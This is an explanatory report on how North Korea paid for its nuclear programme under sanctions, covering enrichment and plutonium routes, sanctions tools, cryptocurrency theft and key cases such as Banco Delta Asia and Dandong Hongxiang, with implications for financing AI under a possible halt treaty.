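# How North Korea paid for nuclear weapons under sanctions, and what that implies for financing AI

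## Background: bombs, sanctions and cryptocurrency

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and has since built an arsenal that outside analysts estimate at about 60 warheads. Over the same years, the United Nations Security Council and the United States cut off most of its trade and nearly all of its lawful banking. Part of the money for the weapons came from stolen cryptocurrency, in a series of thefts that reached about 6.3 billion dollars in a single day at the exchange Binance, on 29 October 2026. This history bears on whether a state shut out of world finance could pay to develop advanced AI, and whether money would be its main obstacle.

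### Two routes to a bomb

The core of a nuclear weapon is made of fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neutrons split its atoms, which release more neutrons that split more atoms. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a primer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, treats the shortage of this material as the main constraint on building weapons. A state can get it in two ways.

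One way to make the material for a bomb is to enrich natural uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope the bomb needs, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at several hundred metres per second. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge adds so little, operators pass the gas through long chains of them, called cascades. Uranium above 20 percent uranium-235 counts as highly enriched, and weapons designers usually want 90 percent or more. Enrichment is slow and expensive because the two isotopes are almost identical chemically.

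The other way to get material for a bomb is to make plutonium in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. Workers then remove the spent fuel, dissolve it and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. North Korea does this at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, with a small graphite-moderated reactor that runs on natural uranium and so needs no enrichment plant. A reactor is harder to hide than a centrifuge hall, which takes up little space and is easy for satellites to miss.

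North Korea mines uranium and has the labour, concrete and basic chemical industry for either route, but it depended on other countries for centrifuges. In the 1990s A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, sold North Korea about two dozen centrifuges and trained its technicians. North Korea then bought materials through a procurement network, the agents, front companies and brokers abroad who buy goods that a sanctioned state may not import. In *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020), Olli Heinonen, a former chief inspector of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cites an estimate by the analyst David Albright that goods bought around 2002 and 2003 could have been enough for 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges.

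A Stanford group studied which of these goods limit the program after North Korean officials showed one of its members, Siegfried Hecker, a hall of roughly 2,000 centrifuges in 2010. *A Bayesian Model to Assess the Size of North Korea's Uranium Enrichment* (Bistline, Blum and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 components, materials and machines that a centrifuge plant requires. The group asked two experts which of them might run short. Raw uranium was quickly excluded, and seven items remained, including special oils, ring magnets and electronic controllers. For each, the group estimated the chance that North Korea had the knowledge and factories to make the item, in which case it would no longer be a limit. Otherwise, the model counted what foreign suppliers had probably delivered. Across 10,000 simulated cases, the tightest bottlenecks were pivot bearings, high-strength aluminium and maraging steel,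 an exceptionally strong alloy.

The study gives a centrifuge's yearly enrichment output as V² × Z × e ÷ 33,000, where V is the speed of the rotor's wall in metres per second, Z is the rotor's length in metres and e is its efficiency. The steel matters because a stronger rotor can spin faster before it breaks, and output rises with the square of the speed. With the study's most likely values, an aluminium rotor (333 metres per second, 14.5 percent efficiency) yields about 0.5 units per metre of length, and a rotor of the best maraging steel (480 metres per second, 60 percent) yields about 4.2. A state without the steel would therefore need between eight and nine times the length of rotor to get the same output. Three Stanford experts supplied the simulation's inputs in 2014, and the study presents its numbers as an illustration of the method, so its ranking of bottlenecks deserves more trust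 than any of its estimates of capacity.

Other researchers thought North Korea was already escaping these limits. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told MIT News in 2013 that he and the proliferation analyst Joshua Pollack had combed North Korean journals, patents and research reports, using propaganda, leaders' travel schedules and state awards to identify the important factories. They concluded that the program relied less and less on foreign technology. Kemp cautioned that while a small subset of critical work had reached industrial scale, other findings pointed only to laboratory success. Heinonen reports no evidence that North Korea bought maraging steel abroad, which is consistent with either home production or undetected purchases.

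### How sanctions work

Sanctions are restrictions that governments place on dealings with a state, firm or person. UN Security Council resolutions can bind every UN member, but each country enforces them at its own ports and banks. The United States also imposes its own sanctions.

A trade ban forbids the sale or purchase of particular goods, from missile parts to coal. An asset freeze requires banks and others to hold the property of a listed person or company, so that the owner cannot move, sell or spend it. Exclusion from dollar clearing stops a listed party's dollar payments from passing through American banks. When a firm in one Asian country pays a firm in another in dollars, their banks usually settle the payment through accounts they hold at banks in the United States. The American bank checks the names against the Treasury's sanctions list and must stop the payment if it finds a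 match. American law therefore applies to a deal between two foreign firms because the payment passes through New York.

Primary sanctions prohibit the sanctioning state's own people, firms and banks from dealing with a sanctioned party. Secondary sanctions penalize foreign firms or banks that do so, usually by cutting off their access to the US market or to dollars. Suppose a Chinese trader sells machine tools to a North Korean front company and takes payment in yuan. American primary sanctions do not apply to him, since neither he nor his bank is American and no dollars change hands. The Treasury can still threaten the bank with the loss of its accounts in New York, and a large bank will drop a small customer to keep them. The threat is much weaker against a trader who works in cash, or a provincial bank with no American business to lose.

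The UN Panel of Experts provided the main public record of breaches of the North Korea sanctions until April 2024. Eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October to continue the reporting.

### A small economy that needs dollars

North Korea has published no regular national accounts since the 1960s, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. The usual substitute is a yearly estimate by South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, which draws on intelligence and trade data. The estimate released in July 2026 put North Korea's 2025 gross domestic product at 38.26 trillion South Korean won, about 26.6 billion dollars, according to Herald Business' *North Korea's economy grows at 3%-plus rate for 3rd straight year* (2026). Income per person was about one twenty-eighth of the South's.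 Recorded goods trade was 3.13 billion dollars, with 2.66 billion of imports and only 470 million of exports, mostly feathers, wigs, toys and sporting goods.

The total may well be too high. *Why and How Estimates of North Korean GDP* (2024), published by the North Korea website 38 North, argues that the bank values output at South Korean prices and so misses inflation in the North and unpaid work for the state. The bank estimates that the economy shrank by 8.4 percent between 2017 and 2022. The economist Byung-Yeon Kim, using defectors' testimony, put the fall at 25 percent. If he is right about those years and the bank is right about growth since, the figure for 2025 would be nearer 22 billion dollars.

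For the weapons program, though, the size of North Korea's economy matters less than its supply of foreign currency. The country needs dollars, yuan and other money accepted abroad to pay for imports, and it cannot print them. At home the state needs very little money. It sends schoolchildren and students to transplant rice without pay. Ri Il Gyu, a diplomat who defected, said he earned the equivalent of 500 dollars a month in Cuba and 30 cents a month in North Korea. At such wages, the government can staff a uranium mine or a centrifuge hall for very little in its own currency. But no foreign maker of bearings will accept North Korean won, and printing more won only raises prices and the cost of a dollar.

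Foreign currency is also what North Korea most lacks. Its imports in 2025 exceeded its recorded exports by about 2.2 billion dollars, or some 8 percent of the Bank of Korea's GDP figure. According to 38 North, years of such deficits forced Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, to run down its reserves and turn to hacking and smuggling. A Bank of Korea official quoted in CNA's *North Korea growth topped 3% for third straight year in 2025* (2026) described a sharp rise in foreign currency earnings from the troops that North Korea sent to Russia. The bank also credits weapons exports with much of the country's economic growth. Feathers and wigs lead the recorded exports, so the customs figures almost certainly exclude weapons, and the true inflow must be larger than they show.

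Theft matters far more to North Korea than it would to a rich country. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion in one operation, about three times the country's recorded exports for that year. The sum taken from Binance equals more than two years of recorded imports, although thieves can rarely spend everything they steal.

### Exchanges, wallets and stablecoins

A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers each keep a copy of. To move a token, its owner signs the transfer with a private key, a long secret number. A wallet is the software or device that holds the key. An unhosted wallet is one whose key only the user controls, with no company in between.

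An exchange is a company that trades cryptocurrencies for one another and for ordinary money. It usually keeps its customers' coins in its own wallets, so a hacker who gains control of those wallets can empty thousands of accounts at once. The FBI blames the largest of these thefts on a North Korean hacking group it calls TraderTraitor.

A stablecoin is a digital token tied to a currency such as the dollar and run by a company, which can usually freeze it. The largest is USDT, issued by Tether. The FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets the standards against money laundering, explains in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) that an issuer can write a stablecoin's smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, to reject every transfer from a blacklisted address. The issuer can also destroy the tokens there. The security firm BlockSec counted 4,163 addresses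 that Tether blacklisted on two blockchains in 2025. They held 1.26 billion dollars in USDT, of which Tether destroyed about 698 million.

Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer and no such blacklist. The computers that keep the ledger accept any transfer with the right signature, whether the signer bought the coins or stole them. An exchange can freeze coins that a thief deposits with it, but not coins in the thief's own wallet. The nearest thing to an exception came in 2016, when most of Ethereum's operators agreed, after weeks of public argument, to install software that reversed one large theft. Some operators refused and kept using the old ledger.

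Thieves find it hard to avoid stablecoins because the unlicensed brokers who turn cryptocurrency into cash typically demand them. FATF reports that North Korean launderers often convert stolen funds into USDT just before exchanging them for cash. North Korean entities also use USDT directly in deals for military equipment and for copper, a raw material for munitions. While the money is in USDT, the company that issues it can freeze the funds if somebody identifies the address in time. Launderers can sometimes get around this, because some stablecoins, such as DAI, have no freeze function, and an issuer may lose control of tokens that others have repackaged for use on another blockchain.

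### Money and inputs

A state under sanctions needs money and the inputs for what it wants to build, such as steel, machines and skills. Governments block the two with different tools. To block money, they work through banks and token issuers to freeze assets, exclude the state from dollar clearing and blacklist stablecoins. To block inputs, they use export controls and cargo seizures, which work through manufacturers, shippers and customs.

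Either block can work when the other fails. The Stanford group noted that samarium, the metal in a centrifuge's ring magnets, is widely available from China, but that a buyer would struggle to find a foreign company willing to break international norms and make the magnets. Having the money does not solve that problem. Conversely, a bank that refuses a transfer can stop a legal shipment of food. Home production avoids both blocks because it needs neither a foreign seller nor foreign currency. It also hides the program. The Press Herald reported Pollack's warning in 2013 that a country which no longer imports a part cannot be caught importing it, and Kemp noted that American intelligence had largely measured the program by counting those imports.

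The two blocks are not fully independent, because money can weaken a block on inputs. A buyer with more money can pay smugglers more, try more brokers and absorb the loss of more cargoes. How much that helps depends on the good. Many firms in many countries sell strong aluminium, so a determined buyer will probably find one that asks few questions. Extra money helps much less if only a handful of firms can make an item and governments watch all of them.

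The same distinction applies to AI, where the input that governments can most readily control is the specialised chip. Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Some people have proposed an AI halt agreement, a treaty under which states would stop developing AI beyond a set level. Other countries might impose sanctions like those on North Korea on a non-party, meaning a state that stayed outside the treaty. The non-party would have to find both the money for a large stock of chips and a supplier able and willing to provide them.

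## 1985 to 2009: the first bombs and the first sanctions

The UN placed no serious limit on North Korea's trade until the Security Council imposed sanctions after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006. American sanctions date from shortly after the Korean War, according to *The Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK* by Ryder, Ham and Park. But for two decades before the test, North Korea could legally trade and bank with much of the world.

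### Plutonium from Yongbyon

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in December 1985, at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had promised it nuclear power stations. Members without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. North Korea put off the inspections until 1992, when its reactor at Yongbyon had been running for about six years. North Korean engineers had based the reactor on a British design from the 1950s whose details were public, and they fuelled it with domestic uranium, so the plutonium cost the state very little foreign currency. Running steadily, the reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

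North Korea had declared that it separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams, but the agency's analysis of samples soon pointed to several rounds of separation. When the agency asked to see two more sites, the government refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the decision a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In spring 1994, workers unloaded some 8,000 fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, and the United States considered air strikes.

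The two governments settled the crisis in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped work on two much larger reactors and left the fuel rods under IAEA monitoring. In exchange, an American-led consortium was to build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs and deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until those reactors were ready.

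The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, but during that time North Korea bought enrichment technology from A. Q. Khan. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, while working for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He used them for Pakistan's bomb, then sold the technology abroad with the help of suppliers and middlemen in Europe, Dubai and Malaysia. Iran and Libya were also customers. Libya's decision to give up its program in 2003 exposed the network, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the next year.

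It is unclear what North Korea paid Khan. Pakistan acquired North Korean Nodong missiles in the same period, and American officials suspected a swap of missiles for centrifuges, which Pakistan's government denied. In 2011 Khan released a letter, supposedly from a senior North Korean official, that mentioned a $3 million payment to a Pakistani officer. The officers it implicated called it a forgery. Even if the letter is genuine, the sum is tiny for a technology that took European firms years to develop.

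In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea over enrichment and believed that its officials had admitted to it. North Korea denied admitting it. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor. In January 2003 it became the only state ever to leave the treaty. The government claimed that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (quoted in Brambley, 2026, *North Korean Sanctions are not leading to Denuclearization*). The American scientist Siegfried Hecker visited Yongbyon in January 2004 and found that the fuel rods were gone from their storage pond. A year later the government announced that it had nuclear weapons.

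Defenders of the Bush administration argue that North Korea had already broken the Agreed Framework, so little was left to save. Critics reply that Washington gave up a working freeze on plutonium over a centrifuge program that was still years from producing enough uranium for a bomb. The critics seem to be right about the timing, since North Korea turned the fuel rods that inspectors had been guarding into bomb material within months.

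### What the government wanted

North Korea's government has always described its nuclear weapons as a defence against the United States. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, blamed the 2006 test entirely on American threats, sanctions and pressure. He said North Korea would not need a single nuclear weapon if Washington dropped its hostile policy (United Nations, *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2006). By June 2009 the foreign ministry was saying it was impossible even to think of giving the weapons up.

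Outside scholars disagreed about how far to believe the offer. In his 1998 history *Disarming Strangers*, Leon Sigal argued that North Korea was playing tit for tat, cooperating when Washington kept its promises and retaliating when it did not. On that view, North Korea would trade away its weapons for enough in return. In 2002 Victor Cha, a political scientist who later advised President George W. Bush on Korea, sorted the possible motives into shields, which deter attack, swords, which coerce neighbours, and badges, which bring status at home and abroad. A government that wants a shield or a badge has much less reason to give up its weapons in a deal.

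The eight-year freeze supports Sigal's argument, but the secret purchases from Khan count against it. North Korea may have wanted a second route to the bomb in case the bargain failed, which would explain both the freeze and the purchases. 38 North's *A New Framework for Assessing Sanctions Is Vital* (2020) cites a declassified 1991 assessment in which American intelligence agencies judged that sanctions alone would not make North Korea abandon the program.

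### Missiles, drugs and gold

Missile sales were probably North Korea's largest source of foreign currency outside ordinary trade. It sold missiles, or the means to make them, to Iran, Syria, Egypt, Libya, Pakistan and Yemen. American military officials in Seoul estimated the sales at 560 million dollars in 2001, when the country's recorded exports were well under a billion. In talks in 2000, North Korea asked for a billion dollars a year to stop exporting missiles, but that was an opening bid and is weak evidence of its actual income.

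Much of this business was legal. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea and found 15 Scud missiles bound for Yemen, hidden under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship go because no international law forbade North Korea to sell missiles or Yemen to buy them.

Estimates of criminal income are much less reliable. *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005), by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, gives roughly 500 million dollars a year for all criminal activity, of which drugs may account for 100 to 200 million. Both figures come from a single Congressional Research Service report, and FinCEN conceded that such earnings are hard to quantify. The evidence of smuggling is stronger. Investigators had linked North Korea to nearly 50 drug seizures in 20 countries since 1990, many of them involving diplomats.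 In December 2004, for example, Turkish officials arrested two North Korean diplomats with drugs worth 7 million dollars.

Counterfeiting drew the most attention but may have earned much less than missile sales. American authorities had seized more than 45 million dollars in "supernotes", high-quality forgeries of US currency, since they first detected them. Even spread over only ten years, that would be 4.5 million dollars a year, and forgers sell their notes for less than face value. Counterfeiting could have rivaled missile sales only if the authorities had seized a very small share of the notes.

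The gold trade was steadier, and it was legal. *Risk* magazine's *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea* reports that the bank bought 9.2 tonnes in the three years to September 2005, earning North Korea about 120 million dollars.

### Banco Delta Asia

Banco Delta Asia was the fourth smallest commercial bank in Macau, the Chinese gambling territory near Hong Kong, with about 340 employees and 35 million dollars of equity. On 15 September 2005 the US Treasury declared it a "primary money laundering concern" under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001. Section 311 lets the Treasury require American banks to protect themselves from a foreign bank, with steps that range from keeping extra records to closing the accounts they hold for it. The Treasury proposed the harshest step, which would shut Banco Delta Asia out of dollar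 clearing, but did not yet impose it, so American banks were still free to deal with Banco Delta Asia.

FinCEN accused the bank of serving North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years. The bank had allegedly given them access to the banking system with little oversight in return for a fee, and accepted large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars. Its owner, Stanley Au, denied the charge. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Behind the Blacklisting of Banco Delta Asia*, he said that the counterfeiting incident was more than ten years old and that the bank had promptly reported it.

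Panicked depositors withdrew 133 million dollars, almost a third of the bank's deposits, without waiting for proof, according to Tracey's *Using the Patriot Act to Turn North Korea's Dirty Money* (2009). Macau's monetary authority took over the bank and froze about 25 million dollars in 52 accounts linked to North Korea. Other banks then began to turn North Korean customers away. By April 2006, at least two dozen financial institutions had cut back or ended their North Korean business, according to *North Korea and Banco Delta Asia*, a summary by the National Committee on North Korea (NCNK), an American non-profit group. In the meantime, the Treasury had warned banks worldwide, and Stuart Levey, the under secretary in charge, had visited several countries to reinforce the warning.

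Few of these banks had any legal duty to act. Levey told reporters that financial institutions had gone "way beyond what they're required to do" under American law, according to The Washington Times (2007). They acted because North Korean business was worth too little to justify risking a run or the loss of their dollar accounts. Banco Delta Asia charged a commission of 1.50 dollars an ounce on the gold, which comes to about 440,000 dollars over three years. The Treasury denied that the measure was a sanction, but it worked as secondary sanctions do. Juan Zarate, a former Treasury official cited in The Daily Signal's *Debunking Six Myths About North Korean Sanctions* (2014), argues that Chinese banks also followed the Treasury's lead, even though their government's stated policy was to oppose such pressure.

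The Treasury's announcement came during the Six-Party Talks on the nuclear program, which China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas had been holding since 2003. Four days later, on 19 September 2005, the six countries agreed on a joint statement in which North Korea promised to abandon its weapons in return for security assurances, energy aid and normal relations. American officials told the Arms Control Association that when the talks resumed in November, North Korea's delegates spoke about little except the bank. In December the North Korean government refused to return until Washington lifted what it called financial sanctions. North Korea test-fired missiles in July 2006 and exploded a nuclear device on 9 October. American intelligence put the yield at less than one kiloton, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

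Washington had turned down North Korea's requests for a two-way meeting more than once, but within weeks of the test it sent its chief negotiator, Christopher Hill, to meet the North Koreans in Beijing. On 13 February 2007 the six governments agreed on first steps, under which North Korea would shut down Yongbyon and readmit inspectors. The United States promised to settle the dispute over the frozen accounts within 30 days.

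Returning the money took more than three months. On 14 March the Treasury finally imposed the ban on accounts for Banco Delta Asia, which ended its investigation and left Macau free to release the deposits. Five days later it announced that the $25 million would go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China, after North Korea pledged to use it for humanitarian and educational purposes. But no commercial bank would accept a transfer from a bank that the Treasury had just blacklisted. North Korea could have collected the money in cash but insisted on a bank transfer, which most analysts took as an attempt to regain access to the international financial system, according to NCNK. In June, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed the funds to Russia's central bank, which sent them through a Russian commercial bank to North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, where they arrived on 25 June.

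The Korea Times (2007) reported that the United States gave way because it wanted the reactor shut, and North Korea would not carry out the February agreement without the money. The legal case for keeping the whole sum was also weak. The Treasury had reportedly judged about 12 million dollars of it legitimate, and some 7 million was linked to foreign customers of another bank in Pyongyang.

### Pressure or provocation

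Many officials and scholars regard this as the most effective sanction anyone had tried on North Korea. A South Korean journal article, *Rethinking Economic Sanctions on North Korea*, attributes its success to its precise target, the willingness of individual banks to join in, and its speed, which gave North Korea no time to prepare. The evidence that the sanction worked is North Korea's response, which suggests the country lost far more than the 25 million dollars in frozen deposits. Those deposits equalled about a twentieth of its estimated yearly criminal income, yet it boycotted the talks over them for a year and then shut down its only working reactor once it had them back.

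*Financial Sanctions & North Korea*, an article in *The Asia-Pacific Journal*, argues that American hardliners used the Treasury's financial measures to stall talks that had just produced a joint statement. The sequence of boycott, missile launches and nuclear test fits this account, and so does Pak's speech to the Security Council. However, North Korea had separated the plutonium in 2003 and declared itself a nuclear power seven months before the Treasury acted, so the bank affair cannot explain why it built the bomb and at most brought the test forward.

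The two readings are compatible. The measure hurt enough to make North Korea escalate, and it also gave Washington something to trade. The concessions Washington got in return were temporary, because North Korea kept its plutonium and could restart the reactor. Tracey sees a link between the measure and the 2007 agreement but doubts that other governments could copy it. Congress had designed section 311 to protect American banks, and he suspects that policymakers discovered its diplomatic value by accident. North Korea was also unusually poor and isolated, with few other banks to turn to. If the measure worked partly because it was fast and unexpected, it would be weaker the second time.

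The case against the bank itself ended inconclusively. FinCEN refused to lift its rule in 2019, citing continuing failures in the bank's controls, but withdrew the original finding in August 2020 as part of a lawsuit settlement (FinCEN, *Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL*, 2020).

### The first UN bans

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 on 14 October 2006, five days after the test. It adopted Resolution 1874 on 12 June 2009, after a second test.

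| | Resolution 1718 (2006) | Resolution 1874 (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Arms sales to North Korea | Ban on tanks, large artillery, warships, missiles and other heavy weapons | Ban on all arms except small arms, which sellers must report five days ahead |
| Arms sales by North Korea | Ban on the same heavy weapons | Ban on all arms |
| Nuclear and missile goods | Ban on listed items and related training | Longer lists |
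| Luxury goods | Ban on sales to North Korea | No change |
| Money | Freeze on the assets of listed people and firms | Call to block any funds or services that could help the weapons programs, and to make no new loans except for civilian needs or disarmament |
| Cargo | Call to inspect | Call to inspect suspect cargo, at sea only with the flag state's consent; duty to seize banned goods and deny fuel to suspect ships |
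| Monitoring | A committee of Council members | A Panel of Experts with up to seven members |

Neither resolution touched coal, textiles, fish or oil, which the Council restricted only in later years. The broadest financial clause in Resolution 1874, the one closest to what had frightened banks away in 2005, only "calls upon" states to act. Lawyers generally read that phrase as a strong request, whereas states must do what the Council "decides" they shall do.

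Enforcement depended on governments, which differed in how willing they were to act. China voted for Resolution 1718 but told the Council that it did not approve of inspecting North Korean cargo. Argentina said it would not pass laws to control dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Japan went much further than the resolution required and banned all North Korean imports and ships. According to the Arms Control Association, governments never used all the powers the resolution gave them because North Korea soon returned to talks. The committee did not name any company for the asset freeze until April 2009, two and a half years after the vote.

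By then the talks had collapsed over how to verify North Korea's declaration of its nuclear activities. North Korea launched a long-range rocket that April and expelled the inspectors again after the Council condemned the launch. It tested its second device on 25 May, and American intelligence estimated the yield at a few kilotons. The day after Resolution 1874 passed, the foreign ministry announced that North Korea would turn all its new plutonium into weapons and begin enriching uranium.

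The arms ban had some effect at sea. In June 2009 a North Korean freighter bound for Burma, the Kang Nam 1, turned back while the US Navy followed it, and within weeks the United Arab Emirates seized North Korean weapons on their way to Iran. But the trade continued. In its first year, the UN Panel of Experts (2010) studied four illegal arms shipments and found false cargo labels, forged manifests, and layers of shell companies and intermediaries between seller and buyer.

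## 2010 to 2017: near-total sanctions and the first intercontinental missiles

When Kim Jong Un took over from his father in December 2011, North Korea had tested two small nuclear devices and had no missile that could reach the American mainland. By the end of 2017 it had exploded a device that most outside estimates put at 100 kilotons or more, and had launched a missile with enough range to reach any city in the United States. Over the same six years, the Security Council went from banning trade in listed weapons parts to banning almost everything the country exported.

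In an early attempt at a deal in February 2012, North Korea agreed to stop nuclear tests, long-range missile tests and enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States promised 240,000 tonnes of food aid. Six weeks later North Korea tried to launch a satellite using a rocket with much the same technology as a long-range missile, and the United States cancelled the aid. In March 2013 the ruling party adopted a policy of developing the economy and nuclear weapons in parallel, which left little room for trading the weapons away.

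### Tests and resolutions side by side

The Council adopted all eight resolutions of these years unanimously, each after a nuclear test or a launch.

| North Korean test or launch | Resolution | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2012: satellite launch | 2087 (22 January 2013) | Asset freezes on more firms and people, including the space agency |
| 12 February 2013: third nuclear test | 2094 (7 March 2013) | Duty to block money and bulk cash that could help the weapons programs; longer lists of banned parts |
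| 6 January 2016: fourth nuclear test; 7 February: satellite launch | 2270 (2 March 2016) | Ban on buying coal and iron, except for "livelihoods"; ban on gold and rare earths; ban on selling aviation fuel; inspection of all cargo |
| 9 September 2016: fifth nuclear test | 2321 (30 November 2016) | Yearly ceiling on coal; ban on copper, nickel, silver, zinc and statues; one bank account per embassy and diplomat |
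| Early 2017: shorter-range missile tests | 2356 (2 June 2017) | More names on the lists |
| 4 and 28 July 2017: first two intercontinental missiles | 2371 (5 August 2017) | Full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood; no increase in workers abroad |
| 3 September 2017: sixth nuclear test | 2375 (11 September 2017) | Ban on textiles, joint ventures and new work permits; cap on refined oil of 2 million barrels a year |
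| 28 November 2017: third intercontinental missile | 2397 (22 December 2017) | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels; crude capped at 4 million; workers sent home within 24 months; ban on selling machinery, vehicles and metals to North Korea |

North Korea fired the intercontinental missiles almost straight up, so they came down in the sea near Japan. Analysts used the height each missile reached to work out how far it would have flown on a normal path. The November missile climbed to about 4,500 kilometres, which implies a range of about 13,000 kilometres. It probably carried a light load, and a steep flight cannot show whether a warhead would survive re-entry on a flatter path. Kim nonetheless announced that the country had completed its nuclear force.

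According to Wertz's *Understanding U.S. and International Sanctions on North Korea* (2020), targeted sanctions began to give way to nearly comprehensive ones in 2016. The 2013 resolutions still mainly restricted inputs to the weapons programs. Resolution 2094 added special lubricants and valves for enrichment plants to the banned lists and made the 2009 financial clause binding. From 2016 the Council targeted the country's income, reasoning that earnings from coal, textiles, seafood and workers abroad helped pay for the weapons (United Nations, *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2017).

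The Council took three resolutions to ban coal, North Korea's largest export. Resolution 2270 covered coal and other minerals that made up nearly half of reported exports, but it exempted trade for "livelihoods" without clearly defining the term, and China's purchases of North Korean coal rose in 2016. Resolution 2321 then capped coal exports at about 400 million dollars a year, and Resolution 2371 ended the exemption. American officials valued the goods banned by Resolution 2371 at roughly a billion dollars a year, about a third of North Korea's export earnings.

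The Council also restricted North Korean labour abroad in stages. The US government estimated in 2017 that nearly 100,000 North Koreans worked abroad and earned the state more than 500 million dollars a year. The Council first froze their number, then stopped new permits, and finally gave governments until December 2019 to send the workers home. Resolution 2397 banned a far wider range of inputs than the 2013 resolutions had. According to Wertz, North Korea imported 1.15 billion dollars' worth of the machinery, vehicles and metals it covered in 2016, about 30 percent of the country's total imports.

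The sanctions still had gaps. None of the resolutions mentions cryptocurrency, as Wertz notes, and navies could not use force to board suspect ships on the high seas. By August 2017, only 77 of the UN's 193 members had reported how they were applying the November 2016 resolution.

### American pressure on foreign firms

In February 2016 the US Congress passed the North Korea Sanctions and Policy Enhancement Act, which requires the Treasury to sanction anyone it finds to have breached the UN measures, laundered money for North Korea or carried out cyberattacks on its behalf. President Trump's Executive Order 13810, issued in September 2017, went much further by allowing the Treasury to sanction any foreigner who had made even one significant purchase from, or sale to, North Korea, whatever the goods. It could also sanction any foreign bank that knowingly handled a significant payment for such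 trade. A Chinese importer could therefore lose access to dollars over a large order of shirts.

The 2016 act also requires Washington to withhold most foreign aid from states that trade in arms with North Korea. A 2017 act lets the United States turn away ships from countries whose ports fail to inspect North Korean cargo, though it had not used that power against any other country by November 2020. By then the Treasury had sanctioned nearly 500 people, firms, ships and aircraft under its North Korea program. About four in five were North Korean, so foreign firms mostly faced the threat of secondary sanctions rather than the sanctions themselves.

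In 2017 the Treasury used section 311 to cut off the Bank of Dandong, in a Chinese city on the North Korean border, from the American financial system. When the Treasury proposed using the same power against Banco Delta Asia in Macau twelve years earlier, the proposal alone started a run on the bank. But Wertz reports that the Bank of Dandong's revenue and assets grew in the year after it was cut off. As a provincial bank, it probably had little American business to lose.

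The big Chinese banks had far more at stake, but as of late 2020 the United States had not penalized any of them, partly for fear of destabilizing the international financial system and its relations with Beijing. Some members of Congress wanted it to penalize them despite the risk. The threat of penalties did lead many of the larger firms to hire compliance staff to keep North Korean business out, so the money tended to move to smaller banks, which had less to lose.

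### Dandong Hongxiang

Most of what the public knows about how North Korean purchases passed through American banks comes from the case against Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a trading company in the same city. US officials said that in one year it handled more than a fifth of trade between North Korea and China, according to a press article archived by News Sniffer. Its owner, Ma Xiaohong, had worked openly with Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, a North Korean bank, until August 2009, when the Treasury sanctioned the bank for providing dollar services to two other North Korean entities, both tied to the country's main arms dealer.

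Prosecutors allege that Ma and three of her executives began planning a way around the ban within weeks. The company set up or bought front companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, the Seychelles and Hong Kong, and opened accounts for them at Chinese banks that held dollar accounts in the United States. When Dandong Hongxiang sold goods to North Korea, Kwangson financed or guaranteed the sale, and the front companies moved the dollars. The American banks that cleared the payments saw only the name of an unknown offshore firm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies* (2016) dates the scheme from August 2009 to September 2015. The department's later *Four Chinese Nationals and Chinese Company Indicted for Conspiracy* counts more than 20 front companies.

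The criminal case rested on primary sanctions, because some of the dollars had passed through a bank processing centre in Newark, New Jersey. On 26 September 2016, 17 days after the fifth nuclear test, the Justice Department unsealed the charges and asked the court to confiscate the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts. The Treasury sanctioned the company, Ma and the three executives the same day. Prosecutors accused none of the banks of wrongdoing.

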